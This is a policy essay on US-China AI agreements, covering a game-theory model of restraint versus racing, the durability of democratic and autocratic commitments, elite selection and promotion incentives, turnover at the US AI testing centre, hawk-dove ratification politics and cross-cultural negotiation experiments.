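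A broken promise of restraint is also easier to hide than a threat that isn't carried out. The absence of a threatened attack is visible to everyone, but a government could exceed a limit on AI training inside a guarded data centre. Suppose that exceeding the limit is worth 6 to a leader and that the domestic penalty if exposed is 8. The expected penalty is 8 times the chance of exposure, so it outweighs the gain only if that chance is above 75 percent. Other governments might make exposure that likely by using inspectors or intelligence agencies to check compliance, which is called verification. Whistleblowers and journalists might raise the chance of exposure more in the United States than in China, though secrecy rules protect military programmes in both.

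### When restraint pays

A government that fears no audience may still keep its word because it wants the other side to do the same. Imagine two governments that choose each year between restraint in AI development and racing. Four quantities describe what each stands to gain:

- R is a government's payoff in a year when both restrain themselves.
- T is its payoff when it cheats while the other keeps the agreement.
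- P is its payoff when both race. Cheating pays best in the short run and mutual racing worst, so T is greater than R, and R is greater than P.
- d is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1.

The agreement may also end for reasons other than cheating, such as a change of leader. Let q be the chance that it survives from one year to the next. Assume that the other side discovers cheating within a year and that once the agreement ends, for any reason, both governments race permanently.

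It is easiest to count everything as a gain over racing. A government that cheats gains T − P once and nothing afterwards. A government that keeps the agreement gains R − P this year. Next year it gains R − P again if the agreement has survived, which is worth d × q × (R − P) today, and the year after that (d × q)² × (R − P). These sums add up to (R − P)/(1 − d × q). Keeping the agreement pays if that total is at least T − P, and rearranging gives the condition

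d × q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. In the table, d stays at 0.9 and one or two of the other numbers change at a time.

| Situation | q | d × q | Required | Does restraint pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable agreement | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Fragile agreement | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | No |
| Durable agreement, bigger prize for cheating (T = 9) | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.75 | No |
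| Fragile agreement, more dangerous race (P = −5) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in how long the agreement is expected to last. The governments want the same things in both. In the fragile case, keeping the agreement is worth about 3.6 more than racing, while cheating is worth 4. A government that sincerely prefers mutual restraint would still cheat, because it doubts the agreement will last long enough to make restraint worth more than cheating. The third row applies if leaders believe a short lead in AI could become a permanent advantage. The fourth applies if they think an unrestrained race might end in disaster for everyone, including the winner.

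The agreement survives only if both governments stay in it, so q depends on the reliability of both. With the original payoffs, restraint requires q to be at least 0.56. If each government independently has a 75 percent chance of staying committed through the year, q is 0.75 × 0.75, or just over 0.56. If each has a 70 percent chance, q falls to 0.49, and restraint is no longer the better choice for either. An unpredictable Washington can therefore make restraint unwise for Beijing even if nothing in Beijing has changed.

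The assumption that racing follows matters a good deal. If a new president might renew an agreement that is still intact, but not one already broken, the outgoing government has more reason to comply than the formula implies. If new leaders always start with a clean slate, a cheater can expect forgiveness at the next handover and has less reason to comply. A known end date is even worse, because each government would have nothing to lose by cheating in the final year. Expecting that, each would also have little reason to hold back in the year before, and the same reasoning can apply to every earlier year, back to the present.

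### Do democracies or autocracies keep agreements longer?

Most of the evidence suggests that policies survive a change of leader better in democracies than in autocracies, so frequent elections need not give democracies a low q. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. It found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader came to power with a different base of support, while such a change had no effect in democracies.

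It matters whether a new leader also brings a new base of support. *Change in Source of Leader Support*, the dataset that Mattes, Leeds and Naoko Matsumura built for this research, distinguishes new leaders who rely on different social groups than their predecessors did from those who rely on essentially the same ones. An American handover from a Republican to a Democrat would be a change of support, while one from Trump to another Republican probably would not. China's next leader will almost certainly come from the Communist Party, which might count as continuity on this measure even if the successor removed everyone who owed a career to Xi.

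*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) later extended the analysis to voting in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. After a change of supporting coalition, democracies were again steadier on UN voting and sanctions, but trade policy became more likely to change in both democracies and non-democracies. The US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and it may be subject to some of the same instability if each new administration treats AI as another trade issue. The evidence on trade is mixed, however, as Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader greatly raised the risk of World Trade Organization disputes in autocracies but not in democracies.

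There is also evidence against the reliability of democracies. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) argues that shifting majorities make democratic states less likely to come to an ally's aid when war breaks out. Fighting for an ally is a harder test of a promise than staying in the alliance on paper. For an AI agreement, the harder test would come when compliance meant holding back a model that the armed forces or a leading company badly wanted.

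The combination of governments may also matter. Brett Ashley Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, found that pairs of democracies cooperated most, but that two autocracies cooperated more than a democracy and an autocracy did. Democratic leaders are better able to bind themselves but slower to adjust if a partner changes course, so autocrats, who can adjust quickly, make awkward partners for them. This is in tension with Mansfield and colleagues' finding that having one democracy in a pair roughly doubled the odds of a trade agreement, though the two studies measured different kinds of cooperation. If Leeds's result is the better guide to AI, the United States and China, as a democracy and an autocracy, are the least promising kind of pair.

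A change of leader can also help. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, which uses the same data on supporting coalitions, reports that a rivalry becomes much more likely to end after such a change. New leaders have less invested in the old quarrel. So although turnover threatens an existing agreement, it could make a better one possible later.

### American reversals and personal promises

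Recent American policy looks less steady than these averages suggest. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China and four other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate had not approved. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Chinese officials, who had helped negotiate the deal, saw that Iran's compliance did not keep the United States in it.

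Domestic rules on AI have been no more durable. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order was not an international promise, but it would have given the government the information needed for an agreement on sharing test results. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release certain models. Participation is voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the planned US-China dialogue.

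The AI talks that opened in Geneva in May 2024 ended when the US administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, since generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without the support of a technical agency. On that view, the talks might have continued under a new president if permanent officials had run them. But the leadership of American agencies also changes with each administration, so the talks would need support from career officials below the political appointees.

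These cases are conspicuous, so they do not show how often the United States breaks its word. They may contrast with the evidence on democratic reliability partly because the alliance studies cover formal military alliances, whereas a president could reverse the Iran deal and the AI order alone. A formal treaty would be safer, but a country can still leave one. In 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved 30 years earlier.

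China presents a different risk. Xi has no scheduled departure, so a promise he wants to keep could outlast several American presidents. But if the promise depends more on his authority than on institutions, nobody can predict what will happen to it when he goes. Iran is an extreme example. The Shah ruled through personal control of the state, and within weeks of his fall in 1979 the new government left the Western-backed alliance he had joined. A succession inside the Chinese Communist Party would be much less of a break than a revolution, but neither side knows when it will come, whereas the next scheduled risk to an American promise is the presidential transition in January 2029.

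Trump said in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while he and Xi were in charge, which tied the relationship to the two men. The Straits Times reported that Xi answered in similar terms, praising Trump's personal efforts and saying he remained committed to working with him. These were opening courtesies, not the terms of an agreement. Taken at face value, though, Trump's assurance puts q in the formula close to 1 until he leaves office but doesn't indicate its value afterwards, which is what Chinese officials deciding whether to slow a five-year project would care about most.

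### Planning for the end of an agreement

Negotiators can prepare for governments changing their minds by including terms for withdrawal in the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that signatories may use to train a model. The scenario assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so reputation is the main reason to comply. It also assumes that governments will revise their view of AI quickly. If they have no lawful way to withdraw, they may be more likely to cheat.

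Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the cap. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period chosen because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre to date took about that long. If a rival outside the agreement began to build one, the signatories would have time to leave and respond before it was ready. The notice period would be short, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements.

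A notice period also reduces the advantage of withdrawing, because the other side learns that the race is about to resume and can start at the same time. It does nothing about a government that cheats secretly. If a cap has a fixed end date, companies that expect it to lapse can spend the final months preparing to train larger models the day after. The US-China trade truce already runs on short terms. The two governments have extended it to 10 January 2027, so each can soon reconsider, but neither can rely on it when planning far ahead.

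## How leaders and officials are chosen, and what that does to talks

Elite selection is how a political system chooses and promotes its leaders and officials. It could affect AI talks by bringing people with certain beliefs to power, rewarding certain conduct once they are in office, or determining whose advice a leader hears. Research on elite selection is about who gets to the top and what they had to do to get there, unlike selectorate theory, which is about how many supporters a leader needs.

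### Engineers and lawyers

The best-known recent claim about the beliefs of the two leaderships comes from *Breakneck* (2025), by Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology. Wang described China as an engineering state, which tries to solve problems by building, and the United States as a lawyerly society, which is better at blocking things. He noted that in 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Chinese Communist Party's top body, had studied engineering, and that every Democratic presidential nominee from 1984 to 2020 had attended law school.

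The current leaders fit the description less well. Of the seven Standing Committee members, Xi Jinping, Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang took first degrees in engineering. The other four studied philosophy, French, political economy and Chinese literature. Xi never worked as an engineer, but Ding spent well over a decade at a materials research institute. One level down, at least six of the other 17 people who joined the Politburo in 2022 had engineering degrees, and several had run space, arms or nuclear bodies, though purges have since removed some members.

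On the American side, Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Rubio are lawyers, but Trump came from property development, and Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick came from finance. The new group coordinating AI policy, the "Super Intelligence Force", fits Wang's description better. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it and named three other members, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). All four have law degrees, although Clayton also has an engineering degree and two of the others made their careers in venture capital and at Uber.

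Even if the contrast were accurate, it would not show which government is more willing to limit AI. Engineers might welcome an exchange on testing methods, or they might assume they can fix any problem later and keep building. Trump said he and Xi had not discussed any definitions in Shenzhen, although lawyers might be expected to insist on them. Wang was mainly explaining why China builds so much and America so little, and did not test whether a leader's degree affects arms control.

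### What a leader's earlier life predicts

Political scientists have studied other parts of leaders' backgrounds more systematically. For *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected the life histories of more than 2,400 heads of government who held office between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start military disputes. One explanation is that they had learned to think of force as useful without experiencing its dangers. The category is coarse, since it might include Xi, who spent about three years in uniform as secretary to a senior defence official.

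Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied a decision closer to AI, whether to pursue nuclear weapons, in *When Leaders Matter* (2015). They found that from 1945 to 2000, former rebels were more likely than other leaders to pursue them. They argued that people who have fought for their country's independence value it highly and are reluctant to rely on others for protection. Mao Zedong, who started China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, is an example. But former rebels often lead countries that have recently been at war and face hostile neighbours, so another leader of the same country might also have wanted the bomb. Statistical controls for external threats reduce this problem but don't remove it.

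Negotiating experience may also change how people bargain. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues recruited 102 policy and business elites, with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, to play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would therefore accept any offer above zero. The elites rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public did, and the more experienced elites tended to demand more.

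A government that is behind in AI might therefore reject a deal that would leave it better off. Suppose a limit on computing power makes both countries somewhat safer but preserves the American lead. Chinese negotiators could find the terms so unequal that they prefer no deal. The experiment can't show how likely this is, because diplomats follow instructions and do not bargain over their own money. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer also compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public, and found smaller differences than many scholars had assumed. He attributed many of the gaps in attitudes to demographic differences, such as age and education, rather than to expertise.

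### What promotion in China rewards

A Chinese official's promotion depends on the approval of superiors in the party. The party's Organization Department assesses candidates, and senior leaders choose among them for the most important posts. The Central Committee has just under 400 members, including non-voting alternates. The Politburo and its Standing Committee rank above it. The party renews all three bodies every five years, and the next congress is due in autumn 2027, so officials who want promotion have less than a year left to impress those who will decide.

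Scholars disagree about what earns Chinese officials promotion. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) followed China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces did better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's whole term mattered more than any single year's results. On this view, the party runs a tournament in which provincial leaders compete to produce growth.

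Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no evidence of such a tournament at the top. They built a biographical database of Central Committee members and estimated which factors were associated with higher rank, using a statistical method designed for rankings that are only partly public. Higher rank was associated with factional ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting provincial revenue, but not with strong growth at any party congress since economic reform began in the late 1970s.

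The two findings can both be right because they concern different kinds of promotion. A provincial leader may need good economic results to keep moving up but need friends at the top to gain a high party rank. Evidence from lower levels supports this. In *China's Local Political Turnover in the Twenty-First Century*, Luo and Qin (2021) found that city leaders, especially party secretaries, were more likely to be promoted between 2000 and 2018 if their economies did well. In *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found that economic performance counted for more at lower levels of government than at higher ones.

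Connections have become more important under Xi. *Experience vs. Connections*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI of work by Ruixue Jia and Yiqing Xu, covers 1,598 Central Committee members from 1982 to 2017. Over the whole period, officials who often moved between local government, ministries, the party apparatus and the army were 9.1 percentage points more likely to enter the Politburo than officials who stayed in one of these fields. At the 2017 congress this advantage disappeared, and having worked with Xi helped far more than ties to the party leader had before. Earlier leaders had also shared power more widely, and Francois, Trebbi and Xiao found signs in *Factions in Nondemocracies* that appointments were balanced between factions.

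Local officials in China who expect to be promoted for economic growth have a reason to attract data centres and AI companies and to play down accidents. Officials who expect to be promoted for loyalty have a reason to repeat what they think Xi believes about AI. If Xi stresses human control, they may report dangers readily, but if he stresses catching up with the United States, they may keep quiet. Whether promotion depends on growth or loyalty, Chinese negotiators could honestly promise to report incidents that local officials have a career reason to conceal.

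The Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1961 is an extreme case of career incentives doing harm. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), by James Kung and Shuo Chen, found that during the famine, provincial leaders who were alternate members of the Central Committee, and could still hope for full membership, took about 3 percent more in excess grain from farmers than leaders who were full members. Kung and Chen attributed the difference to ambition rather than ideology. China's information system is far better now, but an AI accident inside a company is easier to hide than a famine.

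### Elections, donors and appointments

American officials face a different version of the same problem, because voters often fail to reward prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though the study estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars in later damage. A president who negotiates an AI agreement that prevents an accident may also get no credit, because voters would not see what it prevented. Trump cannot run again, so voters' reactions matter less to him personally, but they still matter to his party.

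Donors and investors support different AI policies. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours safeguards. Neither contribution shows that money changed a politician's position, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

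There is better evidence that political donations help people get meetings with officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report an experiment they ran with a political organisation that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. All the people seeking meetings were donors, but the organisation revealed this only to some offices, chosen at random. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they knew the people were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

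Presidents can also bring investors into government, since a new president fills about 4,000 political posts. Trump's first advisers on AI in his second term were the venture capitalists David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. Their expertise was in technology investment rather than in evaluating models, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) noted. But investors do not necessarily oppose restraint. KUNR reported that after leaving the post, Sacks backed a slowdown by AI companies and told their leaders to stop pretending they needed permission.

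### Whose advice reaches the top

A leader with no strong views on AI may act on the advice of whoever has access to them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) describes an example involving Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model. Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, did not usually work on AI policy. But Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was concerned about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Because the White House trusted him, Wiles was receptive, and she helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

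Collin Burns, a researcher with more technical knowledge, had less success that spring. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department picked him in April 2026 to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed him out four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, citing a Washington Post report, says the White House made the decision when it realised where he had worked.

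*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, in which Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had actually started. But the political explanation fits the circumstances, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

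A government has good reason to worry about a tester who recently worked for a company being tested. But excluding everyone with that background would leave few candidates, since most people who know how to evaluate the best models have worked at a handful of companies. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a respected science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director. The centre had three leaders, or intended leaders, in about three months.

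The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that it still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October the administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to two White House advisers, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This could bring technical findings to the president faster, but critics told the Associated Press that it could lead officials to alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked.

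By 20 November Cairncross had also left his post, after outages disrupted American air travel and banking. He was a lawyer and former Republican Party executive. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Sean Cairncross?* (2026) reports that he had told senators he did not have "a technical cybersecurity background". Administration sources blamed his lack of expertise for his removal, though The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) mentions an earlier report that he had left amicably. His temporary successor, Kirsten Davies, has held senior technology and security jobs at several large companies. A crisis can therefore make expertise matter more in appointments. But the turnover means that Chinese officials who want to discuss model testing must keep finding out who speaks for the American side.

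In China, the officials who negotiate may not be the ones who shape Xi's view of AI's dangers. Asia Society singles out Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi's chief of staff and holds a post on the party commission above the internet regulator. Cai can probably get warnings about AI from the regulator or the security services to Xi quickly. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology and could bring Xi the case for faster development. The foreign ministry has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct either man's part of the system. Outsiders know which posts Cai and Ding hold, but not what they tell Xi.

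A leader may also prefer a loyal adviser to a competent one. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a more competent adviser is more dangerous to employ because he can better judge when a plot against the ruler would succeed. A ruler who fears betrayal may therefore accept worse advice. An American president does not face such a coup, but the Burns case suggests that a White House may also reject an expert whose loyalties it doubts.

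### Do hawks make peace more easily?

The reputation that helps a leader reach office can affect whether people at home accept an agreement. Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so when he visited Beijing in 1972, few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi explained this formally in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). Voters know less than the president about whether a policy is wise, so they judge it partly by who proposes it. They learn more about its merits when a president adopts a policy he would normally oppose.

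Suppose 100 AI agreements are possible, 50 safe for the country and 50 unsafe. A dovish president would sign 90 percent of the safe ones and 70 percent of the unsafe ones. A hawkish president would sign 50 percent of the safe ones and 10 percent of the unsafe ones.

| President | Safe deals signed | Unsafe deals signed | Chance that a signed deal is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 45 | 35 | 56% |
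| Hawk | 25 | 5 | 83% |

If voters or senators want to be at least 60 percent sure a deal is safe, they will reject every deal the dove signs and accept every deal the hawk signs. If 50 percent is enough, the dove will get 45 safe agreements approved and the hawk only 25, but the dove will also get far more bad ones approved. So hawks have an advantage in winning approval once they decide to seek an agreement, but they seek fewer.

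Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the first part of this argument in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In survey experiments, they gave Americans stories about presidents with hawkish or dovish reputations who did or did not reach out to a rival. Hawks were in a better position at home to make peace. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when it came from a hawk, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate. The advantage held even when the overture failed. The experiments did not measure how often real hawks make such overtures.

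Senate votes on treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian strategic and intermediate-range weapons show a similar pattern:

| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 (1972) |
| SALT II | Carter, Democrat | No vote |
| INF Treaty | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 (1988) |
| START I | George H. W. Bush, Republican | 93–6 (1992) |
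| START II | George H. W. Bush, Republican | 87–4 (1996) |
| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush, Republican | 95–0 (2003) |
| New START | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 (2010) |

Only two of the seven presidential signatures came from Democrats, and the cases differed in more than the president's party. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of ratification, and the Senate had become more partisan by 2010, when it voted on New START. START II got 87 votes while Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was in office, but his Republican predecessor had signed it.

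Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that dovish presidents can win approval for arms control but have to make bigger concessions to hawks, often by promising more military spending. To get New START through the Senate, Barack Obama backed a plan to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex. A dovish president who wanted an AI treaty might have to promise more military AI in return, which could undo part of what the treaty was meant to achieve.

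A president can be a hawk towards China on AI, a sceptic about regulating it, or both. Trump has largely dismissed warnings from technology leaders, and Clayton told CNBC in September that he did not think a pause was a good strategy, KUNR reported. If either later asked Congress for limits, sceptical Republicans might take the request more seriously than one from a long-standing supporter of regulation. No comparable experiments show whether a hawkish reputation would help a Chinese leader win over the party elite.

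### Would another leader have done the same?

Many scholars of international relations think that a country's position matters more than who leads it. Kenneth Waltz set out the standard version in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that because no higher authority protects states from one another, each has to guard against the others, and those that don't tend to lose out. On this view, an American or Chinese leader who feared that the other side would gain a decisive lead in AI would keep racing regardless of their education or earlier career.

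On this view, Nixon's visit to China seems to have depended less on Nixon himself. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and the United States and China both wanted help against the Soviet Union. Another president might also have gone, perhaps later and with more political damage.

The end of the Cold War is harder to explain without individual leaders. In late 1983, Soviet negotiators under Yuri Andropov walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles. Four years later, Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing these missiles, and he dropped conditions his predecessors had insisted on. Waltz's followers can reply that the Soviet position had worsened, since the price of oil, the country's main export, roughly halved in 1986. But it is hard to show that falling revenue would have forced Gorbachev's predecessors to drop the same conditions.

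Leaders of countries in the same position have the most room to differ when nobody can measure the stakes. Nobody knows how much a government would gain by cheating on an AI agreement, or how dangerous an unrestrained race would be, so two leaders whose countries have the same companies, chips and rivals could judge the same agreement differently.

American chip policy also changed more than the country's position did. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, reversing a Biden-era restriction. Eleven months later his administration adopted the tighter rule that Bessent had sought. This change under one president suggests that advisers matter, though the Nvidia spying scandal had also altered the circumstances.

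### What a fair test on AI would need

A fair test of whether leaders affect talks would compare governments whose leaders changed while their position in AI did not. Ordinary changes of leader are poor evidence, because voters or party elites may choose a hawk when a threat is growing. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided a similar problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth changed after these deaths, mainly in autocracies. Since the timing of the deaths had nothing to do with the economy, the leaders probably made a difference. Very close elections offer a similar comparison in democracies.

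AI talks provide too few cases to repeat this analysis with national leaders. The United States has changed president twice since 2017, while Xi has led China since 2012. Researchers could learn more by studying officials below them, such as provincial leaders in China and agency heads in the United States. They would need to record each official's beliefs about AI before the appointment, because people often adopt the views of the office they hold. They would also need to decide in advance what to measure, such as how quickly an agency reports an AI incident or whether it shares test results.

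Researchers could separate the effect of beliefs from that of career rewards by comparing officials with similar views but different prospects of promotion. They could, for example, compare Chinese officials who are too old for another term after the 2027 congress with younger colleagues who have similar views and responsibilities. If the older officials reported AI accidents more readily, ambition would be the more likely explanation for the difference. China does not publish the incident data this comparison needs, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its test results.

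## National negotiating styles and the evidence for them

Many diplomats believe that nationality shapes how people negotiate, whatever their education, career or instructions. In the strongest version of this view, national habits affect every stage of a negotiation. Some negotiators want to get to know their counterparts before discussing business, while others expect trust to grow out of a clear contract. Some answer direct questions about what they need, and others leave the other side to work it out. One side may insist on settling general principles first when the other wants to start with specific measures. One may be content to wait while the other worries about a deadline. After the signing, one may treat the text as final while the other sees it as a stage in a relationship whose terms can still change.

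If American and Chinese negotiating styles really differ, the two countries could fail to notice that they want compatible things from an AI agreement, or could sign one and later disagree about what they had promised. The evidence for national differences in style comes mainly from practitioners' accounts and from experiments with students and managers.

### What practitioners report

The best-known American account of how Chinese officials negotiate is *Chinese Negotiating Behavior* by Richard Solomon, who worked on China policy at the White House in the 1970s. It describes officials who cultivate sympathetic foreigners as "old friends" and later call on them for help. They press the other side to accept principles at the outset and to state its position first. They may then draw out the talks before settling quickly.

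Solomon wrote the study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The US government classified it because it drew on the official negotiating record, and it became public only in 1995. Notes made at the time are better evidence than memoirs, which people write knowing how things turned out. But the notes in this record were American, so they show Chinese officials as Americans heard them. They also come from the years when Mao Zedong's and Deng Xiaoping's governments were building relations with Washington almost from nothing, and Chinese diplomacy has changed a good deal since.

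The political scientist Lucian Pye interviewed business people about negotiating in China and tried to explain why their Chinese counterparts wanted to agree on principles early. According to *Negotiating with Chinese Companies*, a guide by the law firm Harris Sliwoski, he thought concessions were easier to extract when the details came later. Chinese negotiators could also turn the agreed principles into goals and insist that every practical proposal serve them. In a dispute, they could cite the principles as proof of the other side's bad faith. The guide adds that Chinese negotiators may propose changes immediately after an agreement because they tend not to see a signature as the end of the negotiation.

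Solomon and Nigel Quinney later wrote a similar book about American officials, *American Negotiating Behavior* (2010), for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded to study how to prevent and end conflicts. The book describes American negotiators as businesslike, legalistic, moralistic and conscious of representing a superpower. According to USIP, it draws on discussions and interviews with more than fifty experienced negotiators, both American and foreign. The foreign negotiators' views are useful because people rarely notice their own habits. But the four traits can explain almost anything an American might do, since a compromise would count as businesslike and a refusal to compromise as moralistic.

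Raymond Cohen, an Israeli political scientist, offered a more general explanation in *Negotiating Across Cultures* (1991). He used the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between low-context cultures, in which people state their meaning directly, and high-context cultures, in which a listener has to know the setting to understand the message. In a high-context culture, "that would be difficult" may be a refusal. Cohen treated the United States as low-context and China, Japan, India, Egypt and Mexico as high-context. He drew his cases of American diplomacy with those five countries from memoirs, interviews and histories.

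Cases of this kind often allow more than one explanation. In 1969 President Nixon asked Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, to limit textile exports. In the usual telling, Sato gave a polite and noncommittal answer, the interpreter made it sound like a promise, and Nixon felt betrayed when no limits followed. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that he and a private envoy of Sato's had worked out a secret understanding on textiles before the two leaders met. On that account, Sato made a promise that Japan's ministries and textile firms would not let him keep. The episode would then be an example of involuntary defection and would not need a cultural explanation.

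Researchers in this field can also keep citing weak evidence for a long time. Baber, in *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation*, criticised a 1988 book on Japanese negotiators that offered three anecdotes and no data. Academics were still citing the book decades later.

### What joint gains measure

Researchers give negotiators from different countries the same task in an experiment, then usually compare joint gains, the total value of an agreement to both sides.

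Suppose two governments are designing a channel for reporting AI incidents and have to agree on how quickly to report and how much technical detail to include. Government A mainly wants early warning, so it values fast reports at 80 points and full detail at 20. Government B mainly wants to protect its secrets, so it values withholding detail at 80 points and slow reports at 20.

| Agreement | A's points | B's points | Joint gains |
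|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fast reports, no technical detail | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Slow reports, full technical detail | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Each government gets 30 fewer points if they meet halfway on each issue, even though that looks fair. To find the better deal, they have to discover that their priorities differ. The simplest way is to tell each other, but that is risky because if B admits that secrecy matters most to it, A can pretend to care just as much about technical detail and demand something extra for giving it up. A more cautious government could propose several packages and see which one the other prefers.

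### What the experiments found

Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, compared 47 American pairs, 18 Japanese pairs and 30 mixed pairs in a simulated negotiation. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than pairs from either country. They understood each other's priorities less well and made poorer use of the information they had about them. They were also less likely to recognise the value of an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. These results suggest that negotiating across cultures reduces joint gains even if neither country's negotiators are worse than the other's.

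Most later experiments compare pairs from one country with pairs from another, and so do not measure that cost. Gunia, Brett and colleagues (2010), in *Paying a price*, did this with Indians and Americans. They first surveyed MBA students about trust in negotiations. On a seven-point scale the Indians averaged 4.17 and the Americans 4.50, about half a standard deviation apart. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around the average.)

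They then asked 56 Indian and 78 American managers to negotiate the sale of a cartoon series to a television station. The number of times the station could show each episode mattered more to the buyer, and the timing of payment mattered more to the seller, so both could gain by trading one for the other. They could also add a second cartoon that benefited both, or agree on a rebate if ratings were poor. Afterwards, 75 percent of the Americans but only 31 percent of the Indians identified what the other side cared about more.

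In a further round, Gunia and colleagues recorded 25 pairs from each country and classified what they said:

| | Indian pairs | American pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average joint gains, first round | $3.43 million | $4.02 million |
| Average joint gains, recorded round | $3.29 million | $4.22 million |
| Questions and answers, share of coded remarks | 34% | 55% |
| Offers and arguments, share of coded remarks | 59% | 35% |
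| Pairs that agreed on a ratings rebate | 0% | 16% |

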